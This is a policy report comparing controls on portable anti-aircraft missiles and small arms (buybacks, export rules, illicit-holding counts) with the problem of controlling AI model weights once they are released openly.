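# Portable missiles, small arms and the control of released AI models

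## Portable missiles, small arms and AI models: what is being compared

Man-portable air defence systems (MANPADS) are surface-to-air missiles that one person or a small crew can carry and fire. Armies bought them to protect ground troops from low-flying aircraft. Armed groups have also fired them at airliners, and attacks on civilian aircraft have killed more than 1,000 people since 1970, according to a US State Department estimate that Schroeder (2024) cites in *Persistent Perils*, a study of these missiles in the Middle East and North Africa. For decades governments have tried to keep them, and small arms such as pistols and rifles, away from non-state actors, meaning armed groups, criminal organisations and individuals acting outside government. Governments have bought weapons back, restricted exports and looked into locks that would stop a stolen weapon from working.

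Artificial intelligence raises a related problem. Some developers publish their AI models as files that anyone can download, and software that steers a drone or follows a target can be distributed the same way. In each case, the question is what can still keep the weapon or software from non-state actors once its maker no longer controls it. The answer may differ between a missile and a downloadable file, and even between a missile and a rifle.

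### The missiles and their parts

Most MANPADS have four main parts: a missile, a launch tube, a gripstock and a battery. The missile sits inside the tube, which attaches to the gripstock, the launching mechanism. The operator can detach the gripstock and reuse it with another tube. The battery powers the electronics before launch, and in many models it shares a housing with a unit that cools the missile's heat sensor. *MANPADS Components*, a guide from the US Defense Intelligence Agency's Missile and Space Intelligence Center, lists the same four parts for the early Soviet SA-7 and the later SA-14, except that the SA-14 has a combined battery and coolant unit instead of a plain battery. A few systems, such as the Swedish RBS 70, stand on a pedestal.

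The battery can lie inert for decades, but once activated it runs for only minutes and then needs replacing, according to a research note updated in 2017 by the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva. So a group with a dozen missiles and no gripstock, or with gripstocks and dead batteries, does not yet have a working weapon. It may find a substitute, though. The same note records improvised batteries in Syria, Libya and elsewhere.

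Specialists sort MANPADS into generations, mainly by how the missile finds its target. The most common type homes in on heat. In others, the operator guides the missile by radio or along a laser beam. The first generation includes the American Redeye, introduced in 1967, and the Soviet Strela-2 (SA-7 to NATO), introduced a year later. Their sensors generally had to detect the hot rear of an aircraft, and simple flares could divert them. The second generation, including the Soviet Strela-3 and Igla-1, has cooled and more sensitive seekers. Schroeder reserves the term "advanced MANPADS" for the third and fourth generations, which have better seekers and more resistance to decoys. These include the Soviet Igla, the Russian Igla-S and the Chinese FN-6.

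These boundaries are conventions that change over time. The Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) used only two generations and put the Igla, the American Stinger and the French Mistral in the second, so a count of "second-generation" missiles from that period may include some that a later author calls advanced. The difference between generations also matters less against a large, undefended aircraft than against a fighter. In 2003, attackers in Baghdad fired a first-generation and a second-generation missile at a cargo plane, and the first-generation missile hit it.

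Small arms are a separate category from portable missiles, although people often discuss the two together. A United Nations expert panel distinguished small arms from light weapons in 1997, and the Small Arms Survey's *Light Weapons* (2008) largely kept that distinction. Small arms are weapons that one person can carry, such as pistols, rifles, sub-machine guns and light machine guns. Light weapons need two or more people, a pack animal or a light vehicle to carry them. The panel classed portable anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) as light weapons, although many models need only one soldier to carry them. The more useful difference may be that a rifle, unlike these missiles, has no seeker or special battery.

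### How many there are, and who makes them

More than 100 countries hold or have held MANPADS. Most publications still repeat a US estimate from the early 2000s that puts the world stock at 500,000 to 750,000. The estimate appears in *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report to Congress by the GAO, the US government's audit office. The report also put total production at more than a million missiles and the share outside government control at about 1 per cent, which would be 5,000 to 7,500 weapons.

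These figures are inexact. State Department officials told the auditors that governments do not always publicise the destruction of missiles, and that a missile's useful life depends on how it is stored. Even American records of American missiles were poor. In one country, US officials counted about 30 per cent more Stingers than the responsible office in the United States had on record. In another, they counted the containers without opening them.

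The Small Arms Survey argued in 2004 that the common figure of 500,000 probably referred to missiles alone, and that at five missiles to a launcher it implied fewer than 100,000 complete systems. The ratio came from US deployment practice and is only a rough guide to other countries' practice. For the SA-7, the most numerous model in its table, the Survey had itself reached the total of 175,000 missiles by multiplying launchers by five. Even so, if control depends on a scarce part, the number of gripstocks may matter more than the number of missiles.

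The age of the missiles makes the figures even less certain. Published estimates of the shelf life of the Strela-2M, an updated Strela-2, range from 10 to 22 years. Yet when the munitions specialist Colin King examined Peruvian examples in 2019, he found missiles from 1971 fully functional, and every battery he tested gave the correct voltage for at least 15 minutes. But Syrian rebels told a journalist that none of the 50 Strela-2-type missiles they had taken from an army base in 2012 worked. Both reports can be true, because King's conclusion depended on dry storage, and nobody knows what share of looted missiles has been kept dry.

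Counts of producing states differ because they define production differently. GAO listed 20 countries that had developed or produced MANPADS, and Schroeder writes of "more than 20". The Small Arms Survey's 2008 figure of 31 includes countries that had made important components or had only upgraded part of an existing system. *MANPADS at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet last reviewed in 2023, gives "more than 20" in one paragraph and "over 30" in another without explaining the difference. The lower figure is safer for complete missiles, but it still overstates the number of independent exporters, because five of GAO's 20 countries made Stingers jointly under agreements that restricted exports.

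The technology spread partly through licences and partly through copying. At the end of the 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union made MANPADS. Egypt later took the SA-7 apart and built its own version, and in 1974 it allegedly gave examples to China and North Korea, which both then produced copies. All three countries used state resources to make their copies.

### Model weights, open and closed

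The AI models in this report are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a developer runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The resulting abilities are stored in the weights rather than programmed by hand, and the developer can save the weights as a file.

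According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Using the finished model also requires chips, but far fewer.

With a closed model, the developer or a licensed host keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. This matters little for control, since the weights are enough to use and change a model. Some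 arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. According to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 (large models that others build on) were open-weight, with developers in the United States, China and France in the lead.

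The model is also only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other software, which can include filters that block harmful requests. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model helping with harmful tasks. Developers train some into the weights, and the host runs others in the surrounding software. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained-in safeguards but can run the model without the others.

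Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning takes much less money, computing power and knowledge than training from scratch, and it changes the weights, including any safeguards trained into them. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's ability. This works on closed models too, so some of a model's ability can be copied even if its weights are kept private. Researchers have achieved useful distillation with as few as 1,000 examples.

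NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US Commerce Department agency, names three consequences of releasing a model's weights. Others can adapt the model beyond what its developer intended. The developer can no longer see what users do or withdraw their access. Users can run the model on their own machines, which keeps their data private but also hides misuse. Distribution platforms can take a file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down.

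Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the spread of risk after release as international and irreversible. But Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Several of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases models openly. Their admission that developers lose sight of how people use a released model has some credibility because it goes against the company's interest. Their claim about computing power and expertise suits the company better, so it needs checking against measurements.

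Autonomous weapon software is code, often including a trained model, that lets a weapon navigate, or find, select or follow targets, without continuous human control. This includes both a program that only keeps a drone on course after its radio link fails and one that picks a target out of a camera image. Like model weights, the software is a file, but it needs a vehicle, sensors and usually an explosive to do physical damage, so it may belong partly with the missiles and partly with the models.

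### What control may depend on

Five properties could plausibly decide whether control after release is possible. For now they are questions.

- Can the holder of one make more? Missiles have spread by copying as well as by sale, so the contrast with files is not absolute, and a copied file is useful only to someone who can run it.
- Does it wear out, and does it do so soon enough to matter? A missile's propellant and electronics age. Weights do not decay, though newer models may overtake them, and whether an overtaken model is a safer one is a separate matter.
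- What other parts and what skill does it need, and can anyone withhold them? The candidates are gripstocks, batteries and training on one side, and chips and engineers on the other. Autonomous software also needs something to fly or drive.
- Who makes it? Twenty governments with arms factories are a different set of people to persuade from a changing group of companies, some of which regard open release as a public good.
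- Does the maker stay in contact with it? A closed model's host handles every request. The United States requires yearly inspections of the Stingers it sells abroad, at least on paper. A lock inside a weapon would be a way of keeping some control without any contact, if it held.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

No single kind of evidence covers all five. Case reports on buybacks record how many weapons a programme collected and at what price, but they seldom establish how many remained in circulation or what would have happened without the programme. Statistical studies come closer to establishing cause and effect by comparing places or periods. They need large numbers of similar events, so they can be done for shootings but not for missile attacks, which are too rare.

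Monitoring records are good evidence that a weapon was present. Schroeder's database includes a report of an illicit missile only if there is an image of the weapon or its components, and it grades each case by the source of the image. This keeps out rumours, which are common. For example, the Small Arms Survey describes widely published but unfounded reports that Iraqi rebels had Austrian rifles. The rule also leaves out missiles that nobody photographs, so the totals are closer to a minimum than an estimate. Nearly half of the cases that Schroeder analysed involved incomplete systems, so a sighting does not necessarily mean a working weapon.

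Legal cases show how far a rule reaches and whether a court will uphold it, but they reveal little about how many people obey or evade it. Engineering studies can show that a lock works on a test bench, but not whether armies would buy it or how long it would hold against someone with tools and time. Researchers can repeat laboratory experiments on AI safeguards and vary one thing at a time, but a safeguard that withstands every attack in the experiment may fail against a new one.

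Capability measurements show when an open-weight model matched a closed one on a given test. Inferring real-world harm from a test score is often unreliable. Battlefield observations record real use, but the observers are frequently soldiers or manufacturers with something to advertise, and wreckage rarely shows how much of a flight the software controlled.

Attack records are the closest measure of the harm that controls are meant to prevent. Totals still vary between sources, partly because a missile strike in a war zone can be mistaken for an accident, or an accident for a strike. A year with few or no attacks is also hard to interpret, because controls may have worked or the groups holding missiles may not have wanted to shoot at an airliner.

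## Buyback programmes: case reports and statistical studies

### The Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

In September 1986 Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army fired their first Stingers, American heat-seeking missiles. The CIA supplied the missiles through Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence agency (ISI), which trained the guerrillas and decided who received what. This kept Americans away from the front and made the programme easier to deny, but left the CIA with a poor idea of where the missiles were. *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023) describes an agreed supply of 250 gripstocks and 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year. By August 1987 the guerrillas had fired only 187 missiles, according to ISI. Many groups were saving the rest for the fight they expected against the Afghan government after the Soviets left.

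In 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, the CIA began Operation MIAS ("Missing in Action Stinger") to buy back the remaining missiles. The US government kept its accounts of the operation secret, so Schroeder had to rely on press reports and interviews with former officials for *Global efforts to control MANPADS*.

A senior Afghan police officer told the journalist Uli Schmetzer that the Soviet-backed government in Kabul had once bought Stingers from its own enemies for $10,000 each. Schmetzer's *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away* (1992) reported that by December 1992 the CIA would pay up to three and a half times the original cost of $20,000, or about $70,000. One guerrilla brought two missiles over the border by camel and offered them to a Western diplomat for $40,000 apiece. American offers later reached $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops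 Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*, or more, according to the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015).

The buyback may have raised the price of the missiles. A veteran United Nations official told Schmetzer that the Americans had to outbid everyone else, and a large buyer tends to raise the price of goods that sellers cannot produce more of. But Schmetzer linked the rise to the end of Soviet and American arms shipments to Afghanistan. The two causes overlapped in time, and there are too few quoted prices to separate their effects. By November 1993 the Associated Press was describing a multimillion-dollar black market (*Stingers head shopping lists for world's warlords*, Sioux City Journal, 1993). American money also drew in dealers. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later spoke to a middleman whose father and uncle had entered the trade by buying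 Stinger spare parts to resell to US officials in Islamabad.

Congress reportedly authorised more than $65 million for the operation over three years. That was about twice what the United States had originally paid for the missiles, according to the Roanoke Times' *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994), a short version of a Washington Post report. At $100,000 each, $65 million would have bought 650 Stingers, so lack of money probably does not explain the poor result. Abdul Haq, an Afghan commander, told Schmetzer that most commanders would not sell at $50,000 to $70,000 because they would lose prestige by giving up a Stinger for cash. Schroeder adds that the rebels were still fighting the Afghan air force, and that the resistance was too decentralised for anyone to keep track of the missiles.

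The buying stopped under the Taliban and resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 Dawn reported that US forces had recovered 26 Stingers in Kandahar for $120,000 each, and that more than 200 were still missing. Both figures deserve limited trust because they come from one unnamed person involved in the deals, and the article wrongly calls the Stinger laser-guided.

In January 2005 the Afghan intelligence service began its own buyback, offering an undisclosed sum for any Stinger, working or not, according to *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*, an Associated Press story in The Himalayan Times. Paying for broken missiles avoids arguments about their condition, but it also attracts the ones their holders value least. Bedi, a correspondent for the defence publisher Jane's, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that probably not even the CIA knew how many Stingers still worked.

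Published counts of the missiles are inconsistent, partly because they measure different things at different dates. The table's 1989 figure, from StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001), a post on a military website, is among the least reliable.

| What the figure counts | Number of missiles | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in total | "several hundred" | Small Arms Survey |
| Supplied in total | about 1,000 | Washington Post report in the Roanoke Times |
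| Agreed supply per year | 1,000–1,200 | Kunkle |
| Left in 1989 | about 500 | StrategyPage |
| Recovered by the buyback | "a few dozen" | Small Arms Survey, citing a 2001 article by Fitchett |
| Not recovered by 1996 | as many as 600 | Schroeder, citing Steve Coll's book *Ghost Wars* |
| Still in the region in the late 1990s | 300–600 | Kunkle |
| Held by the Taliban in 2001 | about 100 | US intelligence estimates in the Los Angeles Times |
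| Missing in 2002 | more than 200 | One unnamed source in Dawn |

These numbers cannot all be right. If only 500 missiles were left in 1989, 600 could not have been at large in 1996. Nonprofit Quarterly's *US funded nonprofits to buy Libyan missiles on black market* reports that a spokesperson for the Federation of American Scientists credited buybacks with recovering hundreds of missiles from Afghanistan and Iraq. This may not conflict with the other figures, because US troops collected at least 300 in Iraq alone and the Afghan share could be a few dozen. If so, the CIA recovered well under a tenth of what it had supplied. No Afghan programme could have recovered some of the missiles, including 16 that Iranian border guards kept after seizing the party carrying them.

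### Somalia, Iraq and Libya

A much smaller purchase in Somalia went better. In 1998 Eritrea allegedly gave more than 40 Soviet-type missiles to the warlord Hussein Aideed. In 2003 US operatives bought 41 of them for a reported $500,000, or about $12,000 each. Schroeder attributes the success to two conditions that Afghanistan lacked: one man still held most of the missiles, and he had less use for them after signing a truce with Ethiopia in 1999.

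Estimates of the original delivery range from 41 to 45, with 43 the usual figure, so the recovery rate was probably around 95 per cent. But in November 2002 attackers fired two SA-7s at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and narrowly missed. UN investigators thought Aideed might have sold these missiles in Mogadishu before the American offer reached him.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, looters took many of the estimated 5,000 portable missiles in government depots, and US intelligence analysts tripled their estimate of the world's black-market stock to 6,000. American troops opened collection points that reportedly paid $250 for a launcher and $500 for a missile. Early models were then selling for several thousand dollars on the black market and later ones for more than $30,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation*.

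The total collected in Iraq is secret, but press reports and military announcements document at least 300 missiles. If the tripled estimate was right, about 4,000 missiles had come onto the market, and 300 would be less than a tenth of them. Schroeder suspected that insurgents who knew the black-market price were waiting for a better offer or had already sold. Insurgents also had a use for the missiles because they faced an enemy with helicopters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots* likewise concluded that the missiles were too dispersed, and in too much demand, to be recovered easily. Russia paid up to $1,000 a missile in and around Chechnya under similar conditions, and an official would not tell Schroeder how many it had collected.

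Libya had the largest looted stock, though the usual figure of 20,000 overstates it. For *Missing Missiles* (2015), the Small Arms Survey obtained inventories compiled by a US contractor and the UN mission, which list imports of 17,546 and 18,156 missiles over several decades. Libyan forces had used some of these in training, both sides fired others during the 2011 war, and NATO bombed many of the depots. There were also fewer complete weapons than missiles, because the shipments included several missiles for each launcher. A British official put the number unaccounted for in 2013 at between 3,000 and 12,000.

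The United States committed $40 million to securing Libya's weapons of all kinds. *Addressing the Challenge of MANPADS Proliferation* (Shapiro, 2012), a speech by the State Department official responsible, says that teams searched more than 1,500 bunkers and helped to "identify, recover, and secure" about 5,000 missiles and components. According to a New York Times report that The Hindu reprinted, the 5,000 included missiles that had already been fired or destroyed and missiles that militias still held, so the number actually secured was lower. CBS News' *Libya looks to reclaim 1,000s of missing missiles* shows technicians smashing guidance systems with hammers. They had destroyed 170 missiles when the crew visited.

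It is unclear how much of this was a buyback. American officials said in December 2011 that they were discussing a purchase programme with the interim government (Chivers, 2011, *How to Control Libya Missiles?*). The State Department did not confirm it (*U.S. doesn't confirm plans to buy weapons stolen from Libyan military depots*, 2011). Nonprofit Quarterly described $3 million in American grants to two charities as money to buy weapons on the black market. Shapiro also mentions $3 million for such organisations, but says it was for clearing explosives and securing loose weapons. Libya is therefore better evidence about searching for missiles than about buying them.

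Libya is also a case of disarmament after a war. Shapiro expected many militias to hand their missiles to the new national army as they demobilised, although he admitted that they were reluctant, partly because they thought the missiles useful against ground troops. Two years later UN investigators found thousands still in the arsenals of armed groups with little or no connection to the state. In 2014 the Islamist group Ansar al-Sharia captured launch tubes from a military base in Benghazi, so missiles in official stores were still at risk until they were destroyed. There is no comparable country without a programme, so nobody can say how many more missiles would have been loose in Libya without one.

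### What gun buybacks do to crime

Gun buybacks are common enough to study statistically. In *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) identified 339 buybacks in 277 American cities between 1991 and 2015. Sellers took part voluntarily and were typically paid $25 to $450 a gun. The median buyback collected 157 guns and the mean was 397.

To measure the effect on crime, they used FBI incident records from 245 police agencies, each serving at least 50,000 people. Only 94 of the buybacks, in 43 cities, fall within that sample. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in gun crime after a city's buyback with the change over the same months in cities that had not held one. In simplified form, the model is:

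expected gun crimes = population × exp(b₁W₁ + b₂W₂ + b₃W₃ + b₄W₄ + controls + city effect + month effect)

Each W equals 1 if the city is in a given period after a buyback (0–2 months, 3–5, 6–11, or 12 and over) and 0 otherwise. A coefficient b of −0.05 would mean about 5 per cent fewer gun crimes than expected. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the month effect removes nationwide swings. The method assumes that, without the buybacks, gun crime would have moved in parallel in both groups of cities. There was no sign that it had been moving differently in the months before each buyback.

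Gun crime did not fall in any of the periods. With 95 per cent confidence, the working paper's estimates exclude a drop of more than 1.1 per cent in the first year. The journal version, *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2025), gives this limit as 1.2 per cent. The working paper gives a higher limit for the longer run, 2.3 per cent in one place and 4.0 per cent in another. County death records also showed no fall in gun homicides or gun suicides.

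Gun crime rose by about 7 per cent in the first two months, and the economists suggest that criminals may have expected fewer armed victims. That explanation looks shaky, because the economists' more cautious test gave a p-value of 0.153, meaning that an apparent effect at least this large would occur about 15 per cent of the time by chance alone.

The median buyback removed 4 guns per 10,000 county residents and the mean was 14, while the United States has about 12,000 guns per 10,000 people. If local ownership was near the national average, the median buyback removed roughly 0.03 per cent of local guns and the mean was roughly 0.12 per cent. A proportional fall in crime would be far too small for the study to detect. The criminologist Wheeler (2022) makes a similar objection in *Gun buy back programs probably dont work*, and estimates that city programmes would need to be about 20 times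 larger for their effect to show up against the normal variation in crime. The study is therefore strong evidence that ordinary city buybacks do not noticeably reduce gun crime, but much weaker evidence about what a very large one would do. Ferrazares and colleagues found no sign that the larger buybacks in their sample worked better, but even the largest, in St Louis in 1991, collected only 7,469 guns.

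The buybacks also attracted the wrong sellers and guns. In surveys the working paper cites, 59 per cent of participants were over 55, more than half kept another gun at home, and about a quarter said the gun they sold was not in good working order. Nothing stopped people from buying more guns, either. Worcester, Massachusetts, collected 271 guns in 2015, while one shop there sold more than 3,100 a year.

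Australia's programme differed on all these points. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's police ministers agreed to ban several classes of weapon, including self-loading rifles and pump-action shotguns. Owners had to hand in their banned guns, and the government paid them for each one. The programme took in more than 640,000 guns, about 20 per cent of those in private hands, and cost $230 million. New rules required buyers to register their guns, show a legitimate need and wait 28 days. Australia had no domestic gun manufacturers and imported only about 30,000 guns a year, so replacing the collected guns at that rate would have taken some 21 years.

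Researchers still disagree about the effect of Australia's buyback, as Ferrazares and colleagues recount. Leigh and Neill compared Australian states in 2010 and found that handing in 3,500 more guns per 100,000 people, about the national average for the programme, was associated with a fall of 45 to 78 per cent in the rate of gun suicide. Chapman and colleagues objected in 2016 that deaths not involving guns showed the same pattern, so something else may explain both. Taylor and Li found in 2015 that armed robberies and attempted murders fell relative to sexual assaults, which they assumed the supply of guns would not affect. Earlier studies that followed national totals over time gave mixed answers. The effect is hard to isolate partly because the buyback, the bans and the licensing rules were introduced together, in one country with few states to compare. The package may well have saved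 lives, but researchers cannot tell from the data how much the payments contributed.

The Australian and American programmes help to explain what a buyback needs besides payment. A low voluntary price attracts guns that nobody wants. A high price brings in better guns, but if shops are still selling, people can also profit by buying cheap guns and handing them in. The US Law Enforcement Assistance Administration made this point in the 1970s when it refused to fund an extension of Baltimore's $50 buyback. A ban removes the legal option of keeping a gun, and limits on new sales stop owners from replacing the guns they hand in. The programme must also collect enough guns to make a difference.

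Careful targeting might substitute for some of that scale. Boston's 2006 buyback paid $200 for handguns, required proof of residence and concentrated on high-crime areas. Shootings fell by 30 per cent over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a wider campaign against violence, so its own effect is unknown.

Missiles are harder to replace than pistols because shops don't sell them. Groups can still replace them when a government or a trafficker supplies more. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2001 the Taliban had bought newer Russian missiles and kept their old Stingers.

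### Recovering objects and recovering files

Each of these programmes could partly succeed, because every missile destroyed leaves one fewer, whatever happens to the others. If looters take 20,000 missiles and a programme recovers 99 per cent, 200 remain. Those 200 are still a serious danger, but they allow at most 200 launches, and only if the holders have working gripstocks and batteries.

A file behaves differently. Suppose that 1,000 people each hold a copy of a model's weights, and that each deletes it with a probability of 0.99. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.004 per cent. So the chance that at least one copy survives is:

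1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent

On average ten copies would remain, and one is enough to restore the whole supply. A 50 per cent chance of eliminating every copy would require each holder to delete theirs with a probability of about 99.93 per cent.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that the number of holders is fixed and known, that nobody has a hidden backup, and that someone with a surviving copy is willing to share it. It also assumes that the holders decide independently, which greatly affects the result. If all 1,000 worked for one company and followed the same instruction, they might all delete or all refuse, and the chance that a copy survives could be as low as 1 per cent.

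The number of holders matters just as much. With the same 99 per cent reliability, the chance that a copy survives is about 3 per cent for three holders, 10 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. A leak that has reached only a few known people might be recoverable, much as Aideed's missiles were. Weights published for anyone to download are much closer to the Afghan case, and worse, because there is no list of who has them.

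Buybacks would also work less well for model files than for missiles. The buyer of a missile can take it apart, and the seller no longer has it, but someone who sells a file can keep a copy, and the buyer has no practical way to search every disk and online account where one might be. The seller can also make more copies at almost no cost and sell those too. This is an extreme form of Baltimore's problem, since almost any price would exceed the cost of a replacement. A standing offer for copies of a model could even encourage people to download it.

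### What payment could still buy

If paying for the return of a published file makes little sense, paying earlier might work better, and the missile record offers some support for this. By early 2007, an American programme had spent less than $50 million over five years helping governments destroy about 21,000 surplus or poorly guarded missiles and nearly a million small arms. The Stinger buyback was authorised to spend more and recovered a few dozen missiles. The comparison is not quite fair, because many of those governments no longer wanted the weapons. But the governments were also easy to find, and each could hand over its whole stock in one decision.

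A developer with an unreleased model is in a similar position. A government or foundation could pay it to keep the weights closed, to delay publication until outsiders had tested the model, or to offer researchers access through a hosted service instead. It could also fund better protection against theft. A promise not to publish is easier to check than a promise to delete because everyone can see a public release, though not a secret transfer.

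None of the buyback studies tests an arrangement like this, but their findings suggest two ways it could fail. First, paying one company would gain only months of delay if a competitor soon published a replacement of similar ability. Second, if developers learn that threatening to publish brings a payment, some may threaten to publish models they would have kept closed anyway, or build models for the purpose. A buyer could limit this by paying only for models that already exist and pass some test of danger, but the largest payments would then go to the companies that had built the most dangerous models.

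## Export rules for portable missiles, checked against what armed groups hold

Export rules are meant to keep armed groups from getting portable missiles, unlike buybacks, which try to recover missiles that have already spread. Governments wrote most of the export rules after 2002. Since then, researchers have collected hundreds of photographs and videos of missiles held by armed groups, so what the rules require can be compared with what those groups have.

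### What exporters promised

The attack on an Israeli airliner at Mombasa in November 2002 pushed governments to act. *A Disturbing Market in Illegal Surface to Air Missiles Grows Worldwide* (2022), an article from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, quotes a description of the attack as a "wake-up call". The G8 group of large economies agreed an action plan at Evian in 2003, and the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) issued declarations in 2003, 2004 and 2005. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) collects these texts in *Man-Portable Air Defence Systems*.

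The most detailed rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and related technology. Its members adopted a first version in 2000 and strengthened it in 2003 and 2007. Under the amended text (reprinted in Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018), a government may export MANPADS only to another government or to an agent acting for one. Senior officials must decide on each export individually, and the importing government must first certify the end use. The rules ban exports to armed groups implicitly, by limiting who may receive the missiles.

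The exporter must also weigh the risk of diversion, in which the missiles pass from the authorised holder to someone else through theft, loss, looting or transfer. It must obtain guarantees that the recipient will not re-export the missiles without the exporter's consent and will promptly report any theft or loss. It must be able to check these guarantees, for example by inspecting storage sites. It must also be satisfied that the recipient is willing and able to guard the missiles. The text suggests monthly counts, round-the-clock surveillance and at least two authorised people at every entry to a store. It also recommends storing missiles and gripstocks separately, so that a thief who breaks into one store does not get a complete weapon.

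Recipients should dispose of missiles they no longer need, and members of the arrangement offer to help, if necessary by buying back missiles they sold. *Arsenal Upgrades* (Schroeder, 2026), a study of missiles in Sudan, reports that by the early 2010s this kind of aid and diplomacy had eliminated tens of thousands of surplus missiles and improved security at depots holding thousands more.

The rules cover complete weapons, components, software, technical data and training, and members promise "maximum restraint" in sharing the technology for making missiles. Producers are also to add features that prevent unauthorised use to new designs as the technology for them becomes available.

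The text is not a treaty, and each member applies it through its own licensing system. The UK government's *Guidance on the export licensing of Man-Portable Defence Systems (MANPADs)* (2012) sets out how British officials interpret it. Members must make it a crime to break their export laws, but the text provides no penalty for a government that breaks the rules itself.

APEC, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Organization of American States adopted similar guidelines. The UN General Assembly and the International Civil Aviation Organization endorsed them, which in Schroeder's view makes them as close to universal as possible. But Iran and North Korea, which both make MANPADS, belong to none of the four organisations that adopted the guidelines and have not themselves committed to following them. China is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it belongs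 to APEC.

The guidelines changed what counts as a violation. In the early 1970s Libya supplied Strela-2s that militants used in the first documented plots to shoot down airliners, and in the 1980s the United States gave Stingers to Afghan guerrillas. No shared rule prohibited these transfers at the time, but both would violate the guidelines today.

The UN Programme of Action of 2001 is a political commitment to combat the illicit trade in small arms, and a 2005 instrument commits states to marking and tracing them. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers both small arms and missiles. It is binding, and it requires the states that have joined it to assess the risks of an export, including diversion, before they approve it. Wassenaar members promise only "especial care" when they sell small arms to buyers other than governments. It makes sense that this rule is looser than the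 one for missiles, since many people own rifles legally, while no civilian needs an anti-aircraft missile.

### How the Small Arms Survey counts missiles

Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the Small Arms Survey's Database of Illicit MANPADS, which includes only cases backed by an image. Category I, the stronger of its two grades, holds cases where the image comes from a government body, a UN panel, a journalist or researcher at the scene, or an armed group with an established online presence. Cases from other sources also qualify for category I if the Survey has corroborated the key facts. Category II holds cases where the source of the image is unknown or does not meet that standard. The Survey rejects images it considers false or misleading.

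An armed group is a reasonable source on whether it has a missile, though not on where the missile came from or whether it works. It also chooses what to film and when, so a missile can go unrecorded for years. The first hard public evidence of Chinese-designed QW-18 missiles among Iraqi armed groups was a video that Kata'ib Hezbollah, a Shia militia, released in 2015. Declassified American documents indicate that the militia had access to them by 2010. Yemeni authorities intercepted QW-18s on their way to the Houthi movement in 2013, but the Houthis did not show any in public until August 2022.

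The totals count reports, and one report may concern anything from a single empty tube to a shipload of missiles. They also depend on how many fighters own phones and post videos, which makes comparisons over decades risky. Markings help to trace a weapon, but holders sometimes paint over or alter them. In 2023 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, displayed a gripstock with an oddly shaped "8", which led Schroeder to suspect that someone had re-marked it.

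### What the count found

The database held 406 separate reports of illicit possession or transfer for 2011 to 2021. Schroeder writes in *The Illicit Possession and Transfer of MANPADS* that they covered 32 countries and territories on five continents. Nearly three-quarters of the reports came from the Middle East and North Africa. Soviet-era models made up 81 per cent of the cases in which the Survey could identify the model, according to *Illicit Trade Of Chinese Shoulder-Fired Surface-To-Air Missiles Increasing*, a War Zone article on the same research. In 12 of the 32 countries and territories, the first-generation SA-7 was the only type reported.

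A closer study of the Middle East and North Africa covers January 2015 to August 2023. It overlaps with the global study, so the two totals cannot be added. Schroeder counted 237 reports there, involving at least 12 models in 13 of the region's 26 states and territories. First-generation missiles or their parts appeared in all 13. Advanced models appeared in nine, more than in any other region. Niger and Tunisia had only incomplete weapons.

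None of the missiles came from a Western manufacturer, but that finding covers only one region and one period. The War Zone reports that the Survey recorded small numbers of American, British, Pakistani and Polish systems in Afghanistan, Libya, Mexico and Ukraine between 2011 and 2021. The Mexican case was a single Redeye launcher, which may not have had a missile inside.

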